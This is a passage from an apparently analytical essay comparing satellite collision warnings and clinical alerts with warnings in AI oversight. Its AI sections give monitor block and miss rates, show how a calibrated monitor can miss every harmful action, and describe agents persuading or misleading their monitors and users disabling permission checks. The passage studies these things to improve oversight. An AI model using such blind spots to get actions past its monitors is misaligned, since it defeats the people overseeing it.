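Ancker and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts, meaning that they dismissed them without doing what the alerts recommended. Many of these decisions are correct, so fatigue doesn't explain all of them. A clinician may know that a patient has safely taken two drugs together for years, or has had a vaccine that is missing from the record.

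*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the field, includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. Researchers who use that definition can't test whether fatigue causes the overrides or whether the alerts are simply unhelpful. One hospital staff member interviewed about alert fatigue said they felt none because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

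A change in the override rate can be just as misleading. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts than before. Suppose they had received 1,000 alerts and overridden 930. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that they had always overridden, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

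If we count every conjunction message as a warning, satellite operators should override almost all of them. In the NASA records that Elkantassi and colleagues analyzed, only 315 of 76,225 encounters had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 about 12 hours beforehand. An operator who acted only above that threshold would have taken no action in 99.6% of the encounters.

Better evidence of fatigue would be that people respond less to equally serious warnings after receiving more of them. A high approval rate for an AI agent's permission requests is also ambiguous, because the person approving them may be careless or nearly all of the requests may be harmless.

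### Whether false alarms have desensitized satellite operators

Moriba Jah, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and chief scientist at the space-tracking company Privateer, writes in a column for Aerospace America that satellite operators receive so many false collision warnings that they become desensitized and find the warnings easy to ignore. He adds that some operators choose not to move their satellites after a warning, partly because ignoring earlier ones has not yet led to a collision.

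Jah describes the messages as warnings of collision probabilities of at least 1 in 1,000. At that level, 999 of every 1,000 calibrated warnings would be false alarms, so frequent false alarms don't show that the messages are faulty. He wants better algorithms and data to reduce false alarms without missing more collisions. Those could help, but a stricter threshold alone would not achieve both aims. Even with much better tracking, many justified warnings would still turn out to be false alarms.

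The number of warnings a person has to deal with varies greatly. In Hejduk and Snow's NASA data, even a satellite at 350–500 km had only about eight conjunctions a year with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000. Someone responsible for one such satellite would hardly be overwhelmed, but someone responsible for 100 would get about two warnings a day. Starlink satellites maneuver far more often, but software makes those decisions, so we can't infer much from the number of maneuvers about how many warnings people read.

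Operators also receive several messages about the same conjunction. The NASA archive contained about 11 message records for every encounter that Elkantassi and colleagues kept. These updates could tire operators the way repeated reminders tire clinicians, but they may also contain new tracking data that change the decision. An operator who dismissed the later messages because the first looked harmless could miss a real increase in risk.

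Official statistics don't always show how many warnings operators receive. The National Space Operations Centre's *How we protected the UK and space in June 2026* (2026) reports that UK-licensed satellites faced 12% more collision risk in June than in May, though the risk was below the 12-month average. It doesn't include the total number of warnings or any figures on how operators responded.

Jah gives no measurements to support his claim that operators have become desensitized. An operator who doesn't move a satellite after a warning may be tired of false alarms, but may also have a higher risk threshold for maneuvering, better orbit data or a satellite that is hard to maneuver. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goldberg and Waltz note that satellite operations have made little use of behavioral psychology, and they call for research with working operators. They describe a tired analyst who misjudges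 a late collision warning until a junior colleague notices the danger, but they give no source for the example.

The experiments and clinical studies make Jah's argument plausible, though the air traffic results show that professionals can keep responding when many alerts are false. Operators' own records could help settle the question if they let researchers compare warnings with similar collision probabilities, tracking quality and time remaining, and check whether operators become slower or less likely to act as uneventful warnings accumulate.

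## Warnings given by AI systems and how overseers respond to them

A satellite operator gets a probability from a calculation that anyone can inspect, but people who oversee AI systems increasingly get warnings from the systems themselves. An overseer, who must decide what to do about such a warning, may see a probability, a risk score or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Most of these warnings come from language models, which are AI systems that produce text. The table shows three kinds of warning.

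| Warning | Example | What produces the number |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of an event in the world | A 12% chance that a bank will fail by June | A model reads news and data, reasons in writing and then writes down a probability |
| A monitor's verdict on another AI's action | A risk score of 70 out of 100 for a command that deletes files | A second model, sometimes combined with fixed rules, reads the action and some of its context |
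| A model's doubt about its own answer | "I am 60% sure" | The model writes a number with its answer, or software reads one from the probabilities it gives to possible next words |

### Forecasts of events in the world

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and people answer the same questions. In the published instructions for its own bots, Metaculus requires the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and then give a probability. Some developers run several models and take the median, but no step in this process corresponds to a covariance matrix.

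AI forecasts have nevertheless become very accurate. In the spring of 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters over 99 questions (95% interval: 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found much the same on another set of questions, but it compared the AI systems with human forecasts last collected in 2024.

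These scores measure accuracy, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that a forecaster who discriminates well can score well while being overconfident. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened:

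ECE = Σ (n/N) · |average forecast − observed frequency|

Here n is the number of forecasts in a bin and N is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means the forecasts and the frequencies differ by five percentage points on average.

Wang and colleagues gave eight models 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026. The best model's squared error was about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than that forecaster. Even a calibrated forecaster who always put 75% on one side would do worse on a quarter of the questions, because a forecast does worse than 50% whenever it favors the wrong side.

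Studies of AI models' calibration have given mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on 1,367 events and found all of them better calibrated than the prices on a prediction market. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models reasonably calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance, but typically overconfident about events they considered likely. One model was almost certain of events that happened half the time. The wording of the request also mattered. When asked to give the forecast as a story, two models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

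A model's calibration can also depend on the type of question, so a good record on one type is weak evidence about another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.02 to 0.03 for two models on multiple-choice questions about future scientific results. When asked whether an advance was feasible, every model was overconfident, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31.

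Errors in small probabilities also barely raise ECE. Suppose an AI system gives a 1% chance to each of many events that actually happen 1 time in 10,000. Every forecast is 100 times too high, but they all fall in the lowest bin and the ECE is only 0.0099, which is better than any of the figures above. So an overseer can't use a low ECE to tell whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

More capable models can be worse at forecasting some dangers. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of one probability. In one experiment, the models saw the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic, in which cases were growing exponentially, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. A public health intervention later made the cases fall. Across 27 models, the more capable ones tended to give worse forecasts (rank correlation −0.62).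 When growth was linear before the trend broke, the more capable models did better.

The same problem appeared with real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. The more capable models detected the growth and raised their upper estimates to match, so those estimates were far too high when growth stopped. One model forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation, but still gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

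In forecasts for a simulated strategy game, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the distant future, but worse when they had to give a range. An overseer who picks a model by its score on yes-or-no questions could therefore choose one that greatly exaggerates worst cases. Telling the models that the data were COVID-19 cases reversed the pattern, but telling them that the data came from a hyperinflation made no difference.

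### Monitors that judge another AI's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. Some of those commands can delete files or expose secrets, so developers often have a second model, called a monitor, check them first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the monitor for the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

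Fixed rules let through actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file. A fast filter checks everything else and outputs only yes or no. If it flags an action, the monitor reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's work and 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
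|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 dangerous actions, the true share let through could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The likelihood ratio of a block is how many times more probable a block is if the action is dangerous than if it is harmless. The full monitor blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, so the ratio is about 200. The probability that a blocked action is dangerous also depends on the base rate. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a blocked action has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, so about 49 of every 50 blocks stop something harmless. An action that passes has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of being dangerous.

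Error rates like these do not show whether a monitor is calibrated. Anthropic's monitor gives a verdict, not a probability. Other monitors give a score from 0 to 100, but a score of 70 does not necessarily mean that 70% of actions with that score are harmful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested one of these scoring monitors but left a formal calibration test for future work. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) miss important failures in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence or ask for help.

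### Models that state doubt about their own answers

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models also gave the probability that their answers were correct. These probabilities averaged 88%, but 79% of the answers were correct.

The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages, so an overseer couldn't correct their figures by subtracting nine points from each. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It arises if confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

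One test varied the difficulty of a question while keeping its subject the same. Each model was given a person's sex and current age, then estimated the person's age at death and the chance that this estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables gave the true chance. In the hardest version, which required an estimate within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

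Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. Newer models may well do better still. But life expectancy has good public statistics, so the result doesn't show how well a model would judge its answer to a question on a subject that lacks them.

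Putting a probability into words can add another error. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models explain given risks in ordinary language. Their wording was generally consistent but didn't match the numbers well, especially when describing uncertainty. A sound probability from a statistical program can therefore become misleading when a language model describes it.

### How a calibrated monitor can stay below its threshold

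Poor tracking limits how high a collision probability can go, even if the objects are heading for a direct hit. Weak evidence can limit an AI monitor's probability in a similar way. This is an analogy with dilution, not a published finding about monitors, but the arithmetic follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and the strongest evidence the monitor can ever get has a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 9,999 before the evidence and at most 50 to 9,999 after it, which is a probability of about 0.5%. If the overseer set the warning threshold at 1%, the monitor would never give a warning, because reaching 1% would require a likelihood ratio of at least 101.

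Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor looks for a warning sign that appears in half of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Warning sign | Actions | Harmful actions | Calibrated probability | Warnings at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10,049 | 50 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Absent | 989,951 | 50 | 0.005% | 0 |

The probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the monitor misses all 100 harmful actions. Its probability of detection is zero, and the same is true of a satellite operator whose tracking is too poor for the threshold.

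Similarly, in the earlier satellite example, with a position uncertainty of 1,000 meters, even a predicted direct hit raised the chance of a collision only from about 1 in a million to 50 in a million, a likelihood ratio of about 50.

The overseer could lower the threshold to 0.4%, which would catch half of the harmful actions, with about 200 false alarms for each one caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends, as it does for satellite operators, on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the threshold should be 0.1%, and the original 1% was too high. If it is only 50 times as bad, the threshold should be 2%, and no warning from this monitor would justify a check. Better evidence would help in both cases. On Anthropic's figures, a flag from the fast filter alone has a likelihood ratio of 11, which at the same base rate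 implies a 0.11% probability that the action is harmful. A block after the second look implies a probability of 2%.

A monitor can also give a low score either because it checked an action and found nothing wrong or because it couldn't check it. Suppose an agent is about to run a script, and the prior probability that the script is harmful is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor reads the whole script and finds nothing wrong, that result might be 100 times as likely for a harmless script as for a harmful one, which lowers the probability to about 1 in a million. If the monitor can't open the script, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000. Both figures are far below a 1% threshold, so an overseer who sees only "low risk" can't tell whether the script was checked. Reading the script could greatly raise the probability if the monitor couldn't open it, but would add nothing if the monitor had already read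 it.

NASA distinguishes between "Safe" and "No Conclusion". An overseer of an AI system can often act on this distinction more easily than a satellite operator can. A satellite operator can ask for extra tracking, but the sensors may be busy or unable to see the object in time. An overseer can usually open a file before letting an agent run it.

### What people believe about a model's confidence

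*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The study had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Participants saw only the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

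On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only 59% to 60% for participants' confidence and 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations didn't convey it.

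In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not make them better at spotting wrong answers. A long, fluent warning could therefore convince an overseer without containing more evidence than a short one.

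The researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An overseer who correctly doubts an AI system still needs a better option, such as an expert to ask or time to investigate.

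### Approving a coding agent's requests

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if only 1 in 10,000 were harmful.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to Claude's proposed plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that users don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so we would expect them to reject plans more often even if they paid equal attention to both.

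Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a controlled experiment that the testers knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve it. Claude Code's monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This is the kind of evidence of fatigue that is missing for satellite operators, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

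The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have done them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic used the results to support making its monitor the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of such commands, and users in real work would have to catch them more than three times as often to reach even half.

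A person's approval may therefore be very weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose reviewers approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and 97% of harmless ones. If a command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous before the review, approval lowers that chance only to about 1 in 11,000.

Some users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain some of this gap.

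### Whether more human review makes a system safer

If reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate, asking them about every action could let through more harm than asking about only some. Turan explored this with a simulation. He listed 125 actions a coding agent might take and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A monitor scored each action from 0 to 100, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

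The reviewer made no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeded the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then fell by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. A dangerous action could get through because the monitor never sent it to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it. Turan varied the monitor's threshold to find the share of actions that the reviewer should see.

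| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the system was safer when the reviewer didn't see everything. Turan says that this result follows from his assumption that reviewers tire, and that he did not measure fatigue in real people. Anthropic's study supports the general direction of this assumption but not its form. Its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, whereas Turan's reviewer starts by catching all of them.

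The exact percentages would not carry over to ordinary use. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, so two-thirds of the actions on his list were dangerous by his definition. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who saw 64% of all actions would spend almost all their review time on harmless ones. The safest share to review would probably be much smaller, but it would depend on how well the monitor could pick out the dangerous actions.

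Turan also had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but the result suggests that overseers of AI systems may disagree about which actions are safe. Satellite operators don't have this difficulty, since everyone agrees on what counts as a collision.

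### Where the comparison with satellites breaks down

The collision probability is calculated from an accepted physical model, and analysts can check its inputs against later tracking. A language model's 12% isn't calculated in any comparable way. Researchers can check such figures against outcomes, but only for groups of similar questions, and the results may not apply to a new version of the language model.

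The base rate is also harder to estimate. For satellites, it depends mainly on the size of the objects and the space around them. For an AI agent, it is the share of actions that are harmful, which depends on the agent, its task and the computer it can access. The base rate strongly affects the likelihood-ratio limit. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 would imply a probability of 4.8% rather than 0.5%, putting it well above the monitor's 1% threshold.

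Different AI systems may also make the same mistakes. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models on 104 football matches. The models made similar predictions, although their calibration differed sharply. Suppose an overseer uses three monitors that each miss 17% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of dangerous actions will get past all three. If they always make the same mistakes, 17% will, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Satellite operators have a milder version of this problem when two warning services use the same military tracking data. The football study can't show how similar monitors' errors are, so an overseer would have to test the monitors it uses together.

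Unlike tracked debris, an AI agent can affect what its monitor sees. Claude Code's monitor gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, because Anthropic found that these could persuade the monitor to approve a bad action. An agent can mislead the monitor without intending to, because it may describe a mistaken action as reasonable using the same reasoning that led to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

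A forecast can also change the event it describes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of markets, where a published forecast can influence prices. A warning that a bank may fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and make the failure more likely, or lead regulators to prevent it. A collision warning changes the outcome only if someone moves a satellite. Analysts can still calculate how close the objects would have come on their original paths, but it is much harder to work out what would have happened to the bank without the warning.

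Overseers of AI systems can learn how many warnings they would miss without waiting for a disaster, because researchers can show a monitor or a person a thousand dangerous commands and run none of them. Satellite operators lack this advantage, since nobody can stage collisions to test whether they respond.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in medicine, education and the courts. This oversight is meant to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after technical safeguards. Developers must design the systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much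 on a machine's output.

These requirements concern what overseers can do, but people who can stop a system may still fail to notice when they should. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands provided little oversight, although they could all have refused. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

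Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They found it more rewarding to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistakes they had learned to expect. Both approaches depend on knowing where the system is likely to be wrong, and calibrated estimates of the system's uncertainty could help overseers judge this.

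## How to present an uncertain risk so that people act well

Readers who see only a probability have to work out how high is too high and whether better evidence is available. Designers can put some of that information into the warning. Researchers have compared several ways of doing this, mostly with students who made decisions in a simple game or simulation.

### A probability compared with plain advice

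Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested whether people decide better with a probability or with a recommendation. They used an earlier version of the road-salting game described above. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and not salting on a freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Every player saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a count, such as 20 out of 100 days like this. Others got advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold.

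LeClerc's doctoral thesis gives the results in detail. In the table, the extra cost is how much more a group's decisions would cost per night, on average, than the best possible decisions. The last two columns show mistakes on nights close to the threshold.

| Added to the temperature | Extra cost per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Didn't salt at 17–23% | Salted at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 51% | 30% |
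| Advice | $293 | 2.2 | 51% | 22% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 65% | 10% |
| Count out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 | 54% | 21% |

Players who saw a probability in either form made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. Advice on whether to salt made no significant difference to the cost, although anyone who followed it every night would have had no extra cost. About 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and players followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it.

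Players who saw a percentage also salted too rarely, leaving the roads unsalted 65% of the time when the chance of freezing was 17–23%, just high enough to justify salting. Those who mentioned a cutoff put it at about 31% on average. Most of the 155 players who saw a probability in either form had not worked out when salting became worthwhile, and only two mentioned weighing its cost against the penalty.

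The benefit also depended on which forecasts players saw first. The table covers the 150 players who started with the more accurate forecasts. For the other 134, whose first forecasts had errors twice as large, the format made no significant difference.

LeClerc then tested whether people would be more likely to follow advice if they knew the reason for it. One group read how the computer calculated the 17% threshold. Another read that the advice would pay off in the long run even if it was often wrong on individual nights. Neither explanation significantly increased trust or lowered the average cost of decisions, compared with advice alone.

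In a third experiment, players who got both advice and a percentage had an average expected cost of $1,034 a night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that combining the two works best. But no group saw a percentage without advice, so the experiment can't show how much the advice added. The combination also didn't clearly overcome the reluctance to act on a low percentage, since players who got both still failed to salt on 60% of the nights just above the threshold.

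### Counts out of a fixed number

A count such as "40 in 10,000 jobs like this one" names the reference class, which people often get wrong when they see only a percentage. In Joslyn and LeClerc's experiment, however, counts and percentages led to decisions of about the same quality. Players who saw counts were more likely to salt the roads, whether the risk was just above the threshold for salting or just below it. LeClerc suggests that weather may be an unusually easy case, because people know there have been many similar days.

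Using the same denominator throughout a display should also make risks easier to compare. A risk of 1 in 20,000 is smaller than a risk of 1 in 8,000 despite its larger number, but when they are written as 50 and 125 in a million, the larger risk has the larger number. This is an inference, because the experiment always used 100 as the denominator.

A count such as "40 in 10,000" suggests that somebody has a record of similar cases. If an AI agent does something new, there may be no such record, and the count would make a guess look like a statistic.

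### Comparison with a routine risk

Small probabilities tend to look alike, and a comparison with the usual risk can help people tell them apart. LeClerc tested this with 286 players in another version of the game. On one night, the temperature might fall to 0°F or below, which only a special salt costing $2,000 could handle. Players who didn't use it faced a $12,000 penalty if the temperature fell that low. Some players saw the chance of this as a percentage. Others saw how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, from 3.5 to 13.5 times. The table shows how many used the special salt.

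| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | Percentage | Comparison with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

The percentage made people less likely to act than a temperature forecast alone did, and the comparison made them much more likely to act. Each figure comes from only about 24 people, each making one decision, but the differences are large.

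The 41% of players who used the special salt at a 10% chance of extreme cold were right to do so, if we count only its extra cost. The forecast for that night was 6°F, so the roads would have needed ordinary salt anyway, at $1,000. The special salt cost $1,000 more, so it was worthwhile whenever the chance of extreme cold exceeded 1,000/12,000, or about 8%. LeClerc calculates a threshold of 17% instead, and so counts these players as overreacting.

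A comparison can still mislead, because it gives neither the absolute risk nor the stakes. A collision probability of 1 in 20,000 is about 50 times that of a typical conjunction, but only half the common threshold for moving a satellite. On the game's ordinary nights, players who saw comparisons made worse decisions than those who saw percentages, and trusted the forecasts less. Showing the risk and the usual figure together might avoid both problems, but the experiment didn't test this.

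### Ranges and labels for evidence quality

A range can show readers that an estimate is uncertain, but a forecaster might worry that giving one will look incompetent. LeClerc asked readers of a weather blog about climate change projections. Some saw a single figure, such as a temperature rise of 3°F. Others also saw a 90% chance of a rise between 2°F and 4°F. Among the 784 people whose answers he analyzed, average trust in the temperature projection was 3.62 out of 6 without the range and 3.82 with it. For sea level, it was 3.52 without and 3.77 with. The range clearly didn't reduce these readers' trust and slightly increased it, though people who choose to answer questions on a weather blog may be unusually comfortable with uncertainty.

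If a calibrated risk is 0.4%, and more evidence might move it anywhere between 0.04% and 18%, someone who has to decide at once should still use 0.4%. A reader who treats 18% as the current risk will act too often. The range matters when there is time to get more evidence.

Satcat, the commercial service that shows the maximum collision probability beside the ordinary one, also labels diluted conjunctions and advises operators how to respond. If the maximum is above their threshold, Satcat describes the conjunction as "genuinely serious and worth remediating" and warns that the maneuver may have to be larger than usual. If the maximum is below the threshold, operators need not act unless new tracking changes the assessment.

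An operator who follows this guidance will move more satellites than one who follows NASA's default for "No Conclusion" cases, which is to leave the satellite where it is. So a label that seems only to describe the evidence can also change the threshold for action. A designer who wants only to show evidence quality should keep the label separate from the recommendation. Satcat doesn't report testing whether the label improves operators' decisions.

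### Graded alarms

An alarm with several levels lets people respond differently to strong and weak warnings. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms, which they called likelihood alarms. People did a tracking task while checking a display of four numbers for a signal, and an automatic monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers found that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, the graded alarm did not affect tracking, but it helped people detect signals when tracking was difficult.

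A later experiment recorded how people responded to each level. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, asked 44 students to run a simulated chemical plant. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, and the students had to decide which to repair while also ordering supplies. All the alarms gave 68 alerts, but they divided them differently:

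- The on/off alarm showed red for all 68, of which 43% were true.
- The three-level alarm showed red for 16 (88% true) and yellow for 52 (29% true).
- The four-level alarm showed red for 16 (88% true), amber for 18 (50% true) and yellow for 34 (18% true).

The remaining level was a green light. The students had no other information about the containers, so we can estimate their mistakes from how many alerts they acted on at each level. The last row shows the result if an on/off alarm sounded only for red and amber cases and people always obeyed it.

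| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs (estimate) | Faulty containers missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | 38 of 68 | 22 | 14 |
| Three levels | 28 of 68 | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 29 of 68 | 9 | 10 |
| On/off with a higher threshold, always obeyed | 34 of 34 | 11 | 7 |

Students made significantly fewer needless repairs with the graded alarms, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults. With four levels, students acted on every red alert and two-thirds of the amber ones, but on only one of the 34 yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students may have been treating the four levels as two. If so, an on/off alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well, as the last row suggests.

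The experiment's scoring penalized a missed fault no more than a needless repair, so the students were right to ignore yellow alerts, of which only 18% (about six of 34) were for faulty containers. If a missed fault had been five times as bad as a needless repair, they should have acted on every yellow alert. When a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm, as with satellites, a yellow light could encourage operators to ignore warnings they ought to act on.

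Other experiments found no benefit from grading. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to steer while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, and three-level alerts worked no better overall than two-level ones. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, graded alerts sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. The pilots could check the traffic themselves, unlike the students in the chemical plant. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* let people check whether an alert was true, and found no advantage for graded alarms when checking became harder.

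### How the number may change

A warning can prepare readers for later updates, so that they don't mistake a rise caused by better data for a growing danger. ESA did this for asteroid 2024 YR4. But the impact probability of most newly discovered asteroids never rises, so it would be wrong to tell readers that the number usually rises before it falls.

It isn't a safe rule for satellites either. The earlier conjunction had a collision probability of 49 in a million at a position uncertainty of 1,000 meters. If new tracking halves the uncertainty, the predicted miss distance will probably change too. If the covariance is realistic and the standard formula's assumptions hold, the collision probability then has about a 37% chance of rising. It has about a 20% chance of exceeding the common threshold of 100 in a million, and it can't exceed 200 in a million.

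Those figures would help an operator more than a general statement about the usual path. They show that the number will probably fall but has a one-in-five chance of rising enough to require a maneuver. If a message says only that a rise is normal, people could ignore a rise that matters.

Forecasters may also be tempted to avoid large changes between updates to seem reliable. Burgeno, whose doctoral thesis tests how changing snow forecasts affect trust, notes that making forecasts more consistent can reduce their accuracy. Telling people in advance how a forecast might change should reduce this temptation, but this is an inference from how probabilities behave, not an experimental result.

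### Setting a threshold by a false-alarm budget

If people can carefully check only a limited number of warnings, a designer can set the warning threshold to produce no more than that number. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. The designer limits the share of harmless cases that may trigger a warning, then detects as many dangerous cases as possible within that limit.

In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) used this approach for a system that listens for cars hidden around a blind corner. They tested it on 83 recordings made by a parked car, 42 of which included an approaching vehicle.

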